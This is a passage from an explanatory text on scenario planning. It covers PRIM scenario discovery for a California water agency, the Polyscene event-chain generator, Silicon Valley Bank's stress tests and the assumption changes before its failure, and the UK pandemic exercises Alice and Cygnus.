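| Improve it if reserves fall | 3.2 (0.1) | 3.6 (0.1) | 4.1 (0.3) | 0.3 |
| Make every improvement now | 3.6 (0.5) | 3.7 (0.2) | 3.8 (0) | 0.5 |

In each of these futures, improving the plan when reserves fall costs only a little more than the cheapest strategy. A manager can see this without deciding how likely each future is. Regret also distinguishes high costs caused by a bad plan from those caused by bad luck. In the much drier future, all three strategies cost more than $3.75 billion, so a fixed limit would count them all as failures, even though the third is the best the agency could do.

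However, a strategy's regret depends on which other strategies are on the list. If nobody has proposed a much better one, all of them can have low regret and still be poor.

### How PRIM describes the failures

The usual algorithm for scenario discovery is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher described in 1999 and Bryant and Lempert later applied to scenarios. Each simulated future is a point whose coordinates are the values of the uncertain factors, and the analyst labels it a success or a failure. PRIM starts with a box that contains every point. It tests cutting a thin slice off each side, such as the wettest tenth of the futures or the tenth with the most imports, and makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest proportion of failures. It then repeats this on the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because each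 cut removes so few points that one poor cut has little effect on the result.

Two measures show how well a box describes the failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures.

Suppose a plan fails in 40 of 200 futures. The search might produce these boxes, each of which adds a condition to the one above it:

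| Conditions | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 100% | 20% |
| Rainfall falls by more than 8% | 90 | 38 | 95% | 42% |
| Imports fall by more than 10% | 54 | 34 | 85% | 63% |
| Percolation falls | 36 | 30 | 75% | 83% |
| Population grows faster than planned | 15 | 15 | 38% | 100% |

With three conditions, the box holds 36 futures, 30 of them failures. Coverage is 30/40, or 75 per cent, and density is 30/36, or about 83 per cent. The fourth condition removes all six false alarms but also half of the failures in the box. Most managers would probably stop at three conditions and run a second search for the ten failures outside the box, which may have a different cause.

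The choice is a matter of judgement, and software such as TMIP-EMAT shows the analyst the whole series of boxes to choose from. In an example from *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, an EMA Workbench tutorial, 89 of 882 runs were of interest, and PRIM found a box with a density of 100 per cent. But the box covered only about 51 per cent of the cases of interest and set limits on six factors, more conditions than a manager could easily keep in mind or watch for.

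A box can also only approximate some boundaries between success and failure. If a plan fails whenever rainfall and imports together fall below some total, for example, the boundary is a slanting line. CEVE 421/521's *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, a set of university lecture notes, compares PRIM with two alternatives. Logistic regression can fit a slanting line but assumes that the boundary is straight. Decision trees don't require a straight boundary, but they can fit chance patterns in the sample. With any of these methods, a density of 83 per cent describes the futures in the sample, not the probability that the plan will fail if the three conditions occur.

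### What the agency did with the result

RAND's researchers presented their findings in workshops, which *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents. By 2008 the agency was using the results to explain the benefits of its existing plan to its partners and to argue for going further. Raucher and Raucher, who interviewed the agency's former general manager, Richard Atwater, report that the agency decided to expand and speed up its investments in recycled water and groundwater desalination.

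They also report that the agency chose ordinary scenario planning for its later work, because robust decision making was harder and more expensive and "did not affect their final decision". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the analysis strengthened support for investments that the managers already favoured. Ordinary scenario planning had also shown that, in drier scenarios, the agency would have to meet its recycling goals and use water more efficiently. Atwater himself was unsure whether support for the plan had grown because of the results or because of the experience of working through them with a respected outside institute.

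The managers rejected the probability-weighted method early because they did not believe the probabilities. In a survey at the end, they rated robust decision making slightly more useful than the other two methods, and they rated scenarios the easiest to understand. Many needed a consultant to explain the charts.

Raucher and Raucher describe a more serious disappointment, which came when the researchers widened the search to more than 2,000 cases and could not reduce the threats to a short list. The agency had wanted a short list so that it could choose signposts. Raucher and Raucher say the cases combined different management actions as well as different futures. That may be part of the reason, because conditions that ruin one plan need not ruin another. But the plan may also have had many ways to fail, in which case no algorithm could have found a short description of them.

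The much larger Metropolitan Water District of Southern California had a better experience. Its staff also worried that the method was too complicated, but they already had a detailed model of their system and came to value the method for its signposts. They learned that, within the range they tested, climate change would make their plan fail only in combination with other problems, such as unexpectedly fast growth in demand. *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2013) reports that another Californian agency's plan for the eastern part of its area failed even in conditions only slightly drier than the historical record, so it needed attention whatever one thinks of climate projections.

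### Older ways to screen combinations

Before analysts could simulate a plan in every future, they could check which futures were internally consistent. In morphological analysis, experts make yes-or-no judgements, ruling out pairs of states that cannot occur together. In cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, they score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. A combination of states, one for each factor, is consistent if every factor is in the state that the others together favour most.

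Suppose a region has low or normal rainfall, cut or full water imports, and strict or relaxed rules on water use, which gives eight combinations. If the experts rule out low rainfall with full imports, and relaxed rules with cut imports, four remain. For cross-impact balance, suppose they also judge that normal rainfall favours full imports (+1) over cuts (−1), and that normal rainfall and full imports each favour relaxed rules (+1) over strict ones (−1). Low rainfall and cut imports have the opposite effects.

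| Rainfall | Imports | Rules | Result of cross-impact balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cut | Strict | Passes |
| Normal | Full | Relaxed | Passes |
| Normal | Full | Strict | Fails, because relaxed rules score +2 and strict rules −2 |
| Normal | Cut | Strict | Fails, because full imports score +1 and cuts −1 |

The last row shows a danger in screening for consistency. Imports could fail in a year of normal rain because of an earthquake or a court ruling, but neither is among the factors, so the method discards the future the agency has thought about least. A planner looking for blind spots should read the rejected combinations before discarding them and ask what could cause each one.

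### Polyscene and chains of events

Both screening methods produce end states but not the events that lead to them. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) generates chains of events using automated planning, a branch of computer science in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. Polyscene has no goal and searches instead for everything that could happen within a fixed number of events.

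An analyst first describes the actors, their aims and the events that can occur, with each event's preconditions and effects. The analyst also lists the organisation's concerns and the drivers, the uncertainties that distinguish one outcome from another. Polyscene then applies the usual standards for a good scenario as strict rules. Each action must serve the actor's aims, respond to another actor or prepare for something that does. Events must connect to one another, at least one concern must change, and at least one driver must end up somewhere the organisation doesn't expect. The program returns one chain of events for each outcome it can reach.

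Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis. The drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out. The model allows 14 chains of at most three events, including one in which nothing happens. Polyscene returns two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, an importing country resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. Polyscene leaves out the future the organisation expects, so a company that wanted a surprise-free scenario, as Wack did, would have to write it separately.

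An earlier IBM system also used automated planning, but it ranked its results by likelihood. Polyscene avoids this ranking so that familiar futures have no advantage. The food company Fazer and the insurer Unum have used language models to help write scenarios. These models produce smoother prose, but Abdelwahed and colleagues note that the models' stories often contain contradictions.

For the first test, they modelled China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States with 65 types of event. They set the starting relations from news reports of the week before 1 January 2021 and from tables of alliances, sanctions and similar facts. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With at most five events, Polyscene reached eight of these combinations, and five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight. By 1 January 2026, three of those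 five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran had not fought Ukraine, Russia had not fought the United States, and none of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in all eight combinations had fought.

Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time, but a reader of the news would not pick at random. The starting data already listed Iran as hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States, so naming those three pairs would have caught two of the wars. The researchers also built the system after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. They counted any exchange of strikes on the other side's forces or territory as a war, even one that lasted two days.

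The chains of events are less convincing than the outcomes. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help and then threatens Russia, which attacks. An official who chose signposts from this scenario would have watched for a Ukrainian appeal to Iran. Five events were also too few for the war in Ukraine to overlap with either of the other outcomes, as it did with the war between Iran and the United States in June 2025. With seven events, Polyscene found that overlap.

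The second test covered four shipping routes, again from January 2021, and asked what a disruption could do to a manufacturer's stock of parts.

| Route | What happened by January 2026 | What Polyscene had generated |
|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | From December 2023, attacks on ships made container lines avoid the Red Sea | The diversion, but after a blockage of the canal |
| Panama Canal | Drought cut traffic, and Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail | A diversion, but after a blockage and by sea |
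| Baltimore | In March 2024 a ship hit a bridge and closed the port, and lines used other ports | The closure and the diversion, in that order |
| Strait of Hormuz | None of the generated outcomes | Three outcomes |

The Suez set also contained the combination of closure and diversion that occurred when the *Ever Given* blocked the canal in March 2021. Abdelwahed and colleagues do not count this as a success, because they had used the incident to set the model's thresholds.

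Polyscene missed the event that a manufacturer would care about most. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped production at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. The stoppages are still missing with a limit of seven, although the researchers suggest that a higher limit could reach them. Their results show the same number of outcomes for Suez with limits of five, six and seven events, and a higher limit can only add outcomes. Part of the problem seems to be that the model counts every late delivery as one event however long it lasts, so one very long delay cannot stop a factory.

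### What nobody put into the model

Maersk's trains could not appear in any Polyscene scenario because nobody had included a railway. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that a computer cannot vary something that is missing from its model. This is the main objection to every method in this section.

The water agency's experience supports the objection. Its largest blind spot was the assumption of a stable climate, which researchers exposed when they decided to add climate projections to the model, before they had simulated any futures. If they had used only past weather, even a thorough PRIM search would have found nothing wrong with that assumption.

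But plans also fail through combinations of things that everybody knows about, and people are bad at working through hundreds of combinations. The agency's managers already knew that rain, imports and groundwater mattered. They learned from the search that their plan could survive trouble with one of these but not with all three. Metropolitan similarly found that climate change was dangerous only together with other problems.

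Analysts can also get some protection against unknown causes by varying quantities instead of events. A model run in which imports fall by half covers an earthquake, a lawsuit and a drought without naming any of them. Polyscene's diversion from Suez was useful in this limited way, because the manufacturer's parts would have been late whatever had turned the ships away. But managers may dismiss a number without a reason, as the boiler company's managers might have dismissed sales of 50,000 a year without the story of the fitters.

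A plan that responds to a measured quantity has the same advantage. The agency's rule about reserves works even if no one foresaw why the reserves are falling. But it works only for gradual declines, because a five-year average barely moves in the first months of a sudden loss.

None of this helps when a factor affects the plan in a way the model does not represent, so someone has to notice the gap. At Metropolitan, RAND invited water managers from other agencies to help list the uncertainties, the old remedy of bringing outsiders into the workshop. Analysts could also publish a list of everything their model holds constant, so that people who know the business can object to it.

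## Bank stress tests and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Large American banks have less choice than the water agency had about which futures to simulate. In a supervisory stress test, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, writes a scenario and applies it to every large bank. A bank that does badly has to hold more capital.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Fed had not yet put it through a supervisory stress test, and the main official scenario at the time assumed that interest rates would fall. But the bank's own tests had been showing the danger for years.

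### How a supervisory stress test works

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors are safe as long as some is left. Regulators measure it against risk-weighted assets, a total in which an ordinary business loan counts in full and a government bond counts for nothing:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

The Fed begins a test by publishing a scenario for a hypothetical recession that lasts about two years. Its staff use models to estimate each bank's income and losses in that recession, and work out how far the bank's capital ratio would fall. They compare the lowest point with the legal minimum, which is 4.5 per cent for the strongest form of capital. A bank whose ratio would fall further must normally keep a larger buffer above the minimum.

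For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) chose a severe global recession in which unemployment reaches 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in June that the 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion on loans in this recession, that their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, and that every bank would stay above its minimum. If the models are right, the banks can survive that recession, but the result gives much less information about other kinds of shocks.

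### A bank that passes the test and fails anyway

Suppose a bank has $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of capital. It keeps $10 billion in cash and has lent $30 billion to businesses at interest rates that follow the market. The other $60 billion is in government bonds that pay a fixed rate for years. When market rates rise, buyers pay less for these bonds, because they can get a better rate elsewhere. The loss is roughly

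change in value ≈ −duration × change in interest rate × value,

where duration measures, in years, how long the owner waits on average for the money. With a duration of five years, a rise of 3 percentage points costs the bank 5 × 0.03 × $60 billion, or $9 billion.

The table shows the bank at market prices, in billions of dollars. In the recession, the bank loses a tenth of the money it has lent and interest rates fall by 1 percentage point.

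| | Today | Recession, rates fall by 1 point | No recession, rates rise by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bonds | 60 | 63 | 51 |
| Loans | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Deposits | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | 8 | −1 |

The bank comes through the recession unharmed because its bonds gain as much as its loans lose. In the last column it has lost all its capital, but its accounts may not show the loss. Under American accounting rules, a bank that intends to hold a bond until it matures can keep recording it at cost. Since government bonds also carry no risk weight, this bank would still report a capital ratio of 8/30, or about 27 per cent.

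If the depositors stay, the bank can wait for its bonds to mature and get its money back, though it will earn too little interest in the meantime. If they withdraw $25 billion, it pays the first $10 billion in cash and has to raise the other $15 billion by selling bonds. At 85 cents on the dollar, it must sell bonds that cost $17.6 billion. The sale makes a hidden loss public and leads people to ask about the remaining bonds. Depositors who withdraw early get all their money, so everyone with more than the insured amount has a reason to withdraw at once.

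### Starting from the failure

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators required banks and insurers to run reverse stress tests as well. A firm must identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable, judge how likely they are, and act if the risk is higher than it will accept. A reverse stress test starts from failure, as a premortem does, but a bank can do much of it with its own figures.

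The invented bank would first define failure, for example as being unable to pay depositors on a Friday morning. Its analysts would then ask what could bring that about. Bad loans alone would have to wipe out more than a quarter of everything it has lent. On the bonds, a loss of $8 billion is enough, which takes a rise in interest rates of

8 ÷ (5 × 60) = 0.027, or about 2.7 percentage points.

The loss becomes urgent only if depositors also withdraw more than the bank has in cash. So the analysts would next ask who the depositors are, why they might leave together, and whether higher interest rates could be the reason. Higher rates could well lead to withdrawals, because customers can earn more elsewhere and young companies find it harder to raise money. The loss and the withdrawals are therefore linked, as the water agency's three conditions were.

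When a stress test specifies a recession, analysts can ignore the depositors unless the regulator has included a run. In a reverse test, they have to explain how the bank fails, which they cannot do without considering the depositors. They can still choose a convenient failure, such as a war so destructive that no bank could prepare for it. A board should ask for the mildest set of events that would ruin the bank, because it has the most reason to prevent those.

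### What Silicon Valley Bank's own tests showed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Between 2019 and 2021 its parent group grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion in assets, mostly because customers deposited the money they had raised. Most of these deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. The bank invested a substantial part of the money in long-dated securities.

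After the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision and blamed both "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" and supervisors who had not acted forcefully enough. The review's chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* gives the details (SVBFG is the bank's parent group).

The bank measured interest-rate risk in two ways. The short-term measure estimated how net interest income, the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, would change over the next year. The long-term measure, economic value of equity, is the present value of everything the bank will receive minus that of everything it will pay, so it covers the whole life of the bonds. Higher rates looked good in the short term, because the bank expected to earn more on its loans while paying depositors little, but dangerous in the long term. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*,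 the bank had exceeded its long-term limits on and off since 2017.

The directors had chosen the short-term measure for their statement of how much risk the bank would accept, and had applied it only to a gradual fall in interest rates of 1 percentage point over a year. Managers reported the breaches of the long-term limit to the board's risk committee, but the Fed found no evidence that they told the full board.

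The managers' ghost scenario was that rates would soon fall again. In early 2022 they saw signs in the bond market that a recession was coming and worried about losing income if rates dropped. In March they began to remove the hedges, financial contracts that protected the bank's income against rising rates, and by July none were left. The short-term measure was wrong even about the interest income it was meant to predict. In November 2022 supervisors told the bank that its model had predicted an increase when income actually fell.

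### Changing the assumption instead of the plan

In April 2022 the bank dealt with the breach of its long-term limit by changing its assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. It had to estimate this because most of them could withdraw at any time. The longer deposits stay at a low interest rate while market rates rise, the more the bank gains from them, and in the calculation this gain offsets the loss on the bonds.

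The invented bank shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose it limits its loss from a 1 percentage point rise in interest rates to 15 per cent of its $8 billion of capital. The bonds lose $3 billion in every row of the table.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Gain on deposits, $ billion | Net loss, $ billion | Share of capital | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 | 3.0 | 38% | No |
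| 1 year | 0.9 | 2.1 | 26% | No |
| 2.5 years | 2.3 | 0.7 | 9% | Yes |

By moving from one year to two and a half, the bank gets back within its limit without selling a single bond.

Silicon Valley Bank supported the longer deposit duration with a consultant's study and some analysis by its own staff. The Federal Reserve considers this support poor, because the deposits were recent, the bank had little history to study, its customers were unusual, and rising rates make depositors leave sooner. The bank later exceeded the limit again as customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest.

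Silicon Valley Bank did something similar with its liquidity test, which estimates whether a bank has enough ready money to survive a period of heavy withdrawals. In November 2021 supervisors criticised the test because, among other things, it assumed that withdrawals would build up gradually. The bank introduced a new version in 2022 and failed it. It was about $18 billion short over 30 days at the end of August, and about $23 billion short over 90 days at the end of September. In October the managers revised their assumptions about promised loans and payments within the day, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion in all. The Fed could not establish why they made the changes. The managers were also trying to borrow more and to arrange other sources of cash.

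The bank still assumed, far too optimistically, that a large part of the withdrawals would come between days 31 and 90. Supervisors noted that moving them into the first month could add as much as $27 billion to that month's withdrawals. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold securities and wanted to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

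A bank should change an assumption when it has good reason to, such as evidence that its customers stay longer than it had assumed. These two changes are suspicious because both came when Silicon Valley Bank was over a limit and both improved the result. Boards could protect themselves by asking for results under the old and new assumptions side by side, and by having someone who does not run the business approve the change.

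The bank had reported the long-term measure to investors for a decade but left it out of its last annual report, published 14 days before the collapse, according to Bloomberg Law. Executives' pay gave them little reason to prefer the long-term view. *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, says their bonuses depended on profit and shareholder returns, with little or no link to how well they managed risk.

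The bank's blind spot was therefore unusual, because its staff had identified and measured the assumption its plan depended on, and the limit had given a warning. Nobody with the power to change the plan treated that warning as a reason to change it.

### The official tests that did not reach the bank

From 2014 to 2018, federal rules required Silicon Valley Bank to run its own annual stress test. Congress then raised the size at which the strictest rules begin, and the Fed relaxed its requirements for medium-sized banks. The bank no longer had to run that test, and because of transition periods, its first supervisory stress test would have come in 2024 instead of 2020, as under the earlier rules.

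The Federal Reserve argues that these changes weakened regulation of the bank, and that writing scenarios about its own unusual features might have helped the bank identify its risks. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* objects that the Fed's review blames the 2018 reform instead of inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions.

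Earlier supervisory tests might have done little to expose this danger. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term rates near zero, and the one for 2023, published a month before the failure, had them fall from above 4 per cent to near zero. In those scenarios the bank would have suffered loan losses, but its bonds would have gained value, as they do in the recession column of the invented example. A good result could have reassured its directors. The old rule about company-run tests might have helped more if the bank had chosen a scenario with rising rates and acted on what it found. Its record with the tests it did run gives some reason to doubt that it would have done so.

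Standard measures of liquidity had the same weakness. The Fed calculated that the bank would have passed a reduced version of a common 30-day liquidity rule every month from March 2022 to February 2023, scoring about 102 per cent, even though it was failing its own test for much of that time. It would have failed the full version, which would have applied without the reforms, scoring 91 per cent in December and 83 per cent in February. A stricter common rule could therefore have exposed a problem that the official recession scenarios would probably have missed.

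### One scenario for every bank

A shared scenario can give every bank the same blind spot. Banks hold capital against the dangers in the official recession scenario and have less reason to measure other dangers. If rates fall in every test, long-dated bonds look like protection to every bank, and a rise in rates hurts many of them together. Governments run a similar risk when they plan for an emergency using a single worst case, as Britain did for pandemics.

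Regulators have good reasons to give every bank the same scenario. They can compare banks only if they all face the same shock, and they need to know what happens when many banks lose money at once. Falling rates are also consistent with a recession, since central banks usually cut rates when the economy shrinks. But inflation can force central banks to raise rates during a recession, as in the 1970s, and a scenario writer who insists on the usual pattern will omit that possibility.

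The Fed's supervisors knew more than they put into the scenario. Their risk report for 2021 had focused on the effects of low rates, but in June 2022 a special report listed Silicon Valley Bank among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. On 14 February 2023 staff briefed the Fed's governors on the danger of rising rates and used the bank as an example. The review concludes that these analyses did not consider a rapid outflow of deposits. Kupiec (2023), a critic of the Fed who testified to the Senate, said that the Fed's November 2022 financial stability report had highlighted none of the issues that caused the bank to fail. However, another Fed report that month did describe how higher rates reduce the value of banks' securities.

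One answer is to use several scenarios. In September 2022 the Bank of England announced a test in which high inflation pushed its interest rate to 6 per cent during a deep recession, which shows that a regulator could choose such a scenario at the time. The Fed began to add exploratory scenarios in 2023, at first only for the trading positions of the largest banks. In 2024 it examined all the tested banks in a moderate recession with rising rates and a jump in the cost of deposits, which is much closer to what happened to Silicon Valley Bank. However, the results did not affect how much capital the banks needed, so a bank that did badly had less reason to change.

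In the main scenario of the Federal Reserve's June 2026 stress test results, interest rates still fell and banks' securities still gained value, though by less than the year before.

### Publishing the test in advance

The Fed used to publish its scenario early each year but withheld important details of its models. The largest banks had long wanted more disclosure. Hintze (2026) traces the Fed's October 2025 proposals to a 2024 lawsuit alleging that opaque models produced volatile results. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* lists what the Fed would publish about its models, including their equations, variables and assumptions. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describe the proposed calendar, under which the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments, and publish final scenarios by 15 February.

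The Fed tried this with the 2026 scenarios, and the final versions were "substantially similar" to the drafts (Federal Reserve, 2026). It also froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in response to comments.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed made the new system permanent by a board vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year it will invite comments on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. The rules also adjust the calendar and finalize the models for 2027, according to a Brazilian news report (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes together to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

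Michael Barr, who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, cast the vote against the rules. He argued that they significantly weaken the test and that it will no longer be a credible measure of whether the largest banks have enough capital.

Publishing the Fed's models and scenarios helps find blind spots, because outsiders can point out what the models leave out. A mistaken assumption in a secret model can go unnoticed for years. But a bank that knows the scenario and the equations can also calculate which assets will make its result look best. Suppose the invented bank knows that the next test will be the same recession with falling rates, and this time it changes its plan by replacing $10 billion of loans with bonds. In the test, its capital now rises to $9.5 billion instead of staying at $8 billion. But if rates rise by 3 points, its capital falls to minus $2.5 billion instead of minus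 $1 billion.

A bank's ability to adjust its assets for the test depends on whether the Fed publishes the draft scenario before or after it records those assets. If the draft comes first, the bank can rearrange its assets for the test and move them back later. If the Fed records the assets first, the bank can adjust only by guessing the scenario, though this is easy when the scenario hardly changes from year to year. The old system already had this weakness, because any banker could expect a deep recession with falling rates and property prices.

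The new rules include some protection against banks preparing for a single shock. Banks with large trading positions will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, so a bank must be able to withstand both to get a good result. The change does not cover bonds that a bank plans to hold until they mature, where losses from a slow rise in rates can go unnoticed. The Fed could also add a recession with rising rates to the main test and count the worse result there. Even if banks knew about both recessions in advance, buying more long-dated bonds would no longer be an easy way to pass.

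## British pandemic exercises before and after Covid-19

For years the British government planned for pandemics much as the Fed tests banks, with one severe scenario, an influenza pandemic, that everyone had to use. Officials also held exercises in which the people who would manage an emergency acted out their response to an imaginary one. In February 2016 they spent a day on a coronavirus outbreak. Four years later a different coronavirus caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and by June 2023 Britain had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving the disease.

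Heather Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) concluded that the government's planning had failed its citizens. Hallett, a former judge, chairs the public pandemic inquiry, which can compel people to give evidence.

### One worst case for every pandemic

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of British ministries, kept a list of emergencies that might strike the country. For each one, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a version that would be hard to cope with but was still plausible. Ministries and local services then prepared for that version. The Cabinet Office said these scenarios were not predictions, but Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, had already worried that people would treat them that way.

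The health department wrote two scenarios for infectious diseases.

| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from a new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In 2019 the larger figure was 4,100 times the smaller one, with no scenario in between. Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Their expert committee had said an outbreak of that size was likely. The department used SARS as its only model even though the committee had also said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that size.

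When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic within ten years is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

The government's only pandemic strategy, the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die if no treatment worked. In a country of 67 million, that is 837,500 deaths. The strategy described containing the virus as almost certainly impossible and called for healthy people to carry on with normal life for as long as they could. Public services were supposed to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks.

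### Exercise Alice

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS, another coronavirus disease, to South Korea and started an outbreak in its hospitals. MERS has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, invited officials to a one-day tabletop exercise to find out how the British health system would respond to a similar outbreak (Davies, 2016).

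In a tabletop exercise, the organisers describe the start of an emergency and ask the participants what they would do. They then add developments that force the participants to revisit their answers. Nobody moves a patient or opens a ward, so the exercise is cheap, and people can admit that they don't know who is responsible for something. Afterwards the organisers write a report with a list of actions. Their choices about who takes part, when the scenario starts and how far it goes largely determine what the participants can discover.

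Exercise Alice took place on 15 February 2016. The participants came from the health department, NHS England and Public Health England, which was then the agency responsible for controlling disease. Observers came from Scotland and Wales. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) lists finding possible gaps in planning among the exercise's aims. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases, who had been in contact with 650 people.

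The participants asked how South Korea had stopped its outbreak, and learned that it had quarantined about 17,000 people and taken travellers' temperatures. They discussed whether to put people in hotels, whether isolation should be compulsory and whether the law allowed it. Their 12 actions included developing a test with a plan to expand capacity, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The London Economic reports that they also wanted enough protective equipment and an online tool for contact tracing (finding and warning the people a patient may have infected).

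In one day, they raised many of the questions that ministers would face in 2020, but only for a small outbreak. The imaginary patients had 13 contacts each. At that rate, 10,000 patients would have 130,000 contacts, far more than a few specialists could telephone. According to Hallett, no exercise in any of the four UK nations tested a large epidemic of a new disease other than influenza.

The health department never assigned the 12 actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of them. It did not finish the briefing on South Korea or the planning for quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not hear of the exercise until autumn 2022.

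### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, six prisons and eight of the 42 local resilience forums, in which councils, the police and other services plan for emergencies. They played their own roles around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

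The organisers' report, which the government eventually released as Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), contained 22 detailed lessons. Its main conclusion was that Britain's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic. Organisations had planned separately, and many people relied on their memories of 2009 instead of reading the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would then need much more support. Cygnus revealed that the hospitals' plan depended on care homes, much as the boiler company's plan depended on fitters.

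In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed the results with the prime minister, Theresa May. They agreed to consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to study more radical ways of controlling transmission. If officials had done this work, they would have examined the assumptions that failed in 2020. But the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, the officials responsible for following up Cygnus, included none of the three items in its work plan, and the committee of ministers did not meet again.

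By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. That October the government told Parliament that it had accepted and acted on all 22 recommendations (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Both can be true, because a department can act on a recommendation without completing it.

### Whether influenza was the wrong choice

Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic", but she accepts that influenza was and still is the greatest predictable threat. Experts throughout the Western world gave their governments the same advice. Influenza caused every respiratory pandemic between 1889 and 2019, except possibly the one that began in 1889.

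Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. Her unit lacked the staff to develop several pandemic scenarios, and the system relied on adaptable general capabilities. Two of the Inquiry's own experts said it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19, and Hallett agreed.

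Some earlier preparations were useful during Covid-19. Officials had drafted an influenza bill that they could quickly adapt. Wormald said that the country as a whole never ran out of protective equipment, although some places did. Ministers also argued that preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union had helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supply chains.

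Hallett argues that officials could have given influenza priority without excluding everything else. SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The 2011 strategy had also claimed to be adaptable to other diseases, but the government practically abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

Planners in 2016 could have found this gap without predicting Covid-19. Two kinds of disease, influenza and everything else, and two sizes of outbreak make four combinations, and Britain had written scenarios for two. The same organisations had taken part in both Alice and Cygnus, eight months apart, and only had to ask what would happen if the disease in Alice spread on the scale of the one in Cygnus. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had asked. A small team could have written a rough scenario for that combination in a few days, so Hammond's point about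 staff is a better reason for not having detailed plans than for not having asked the question.

### Taking the spread of disease for granted

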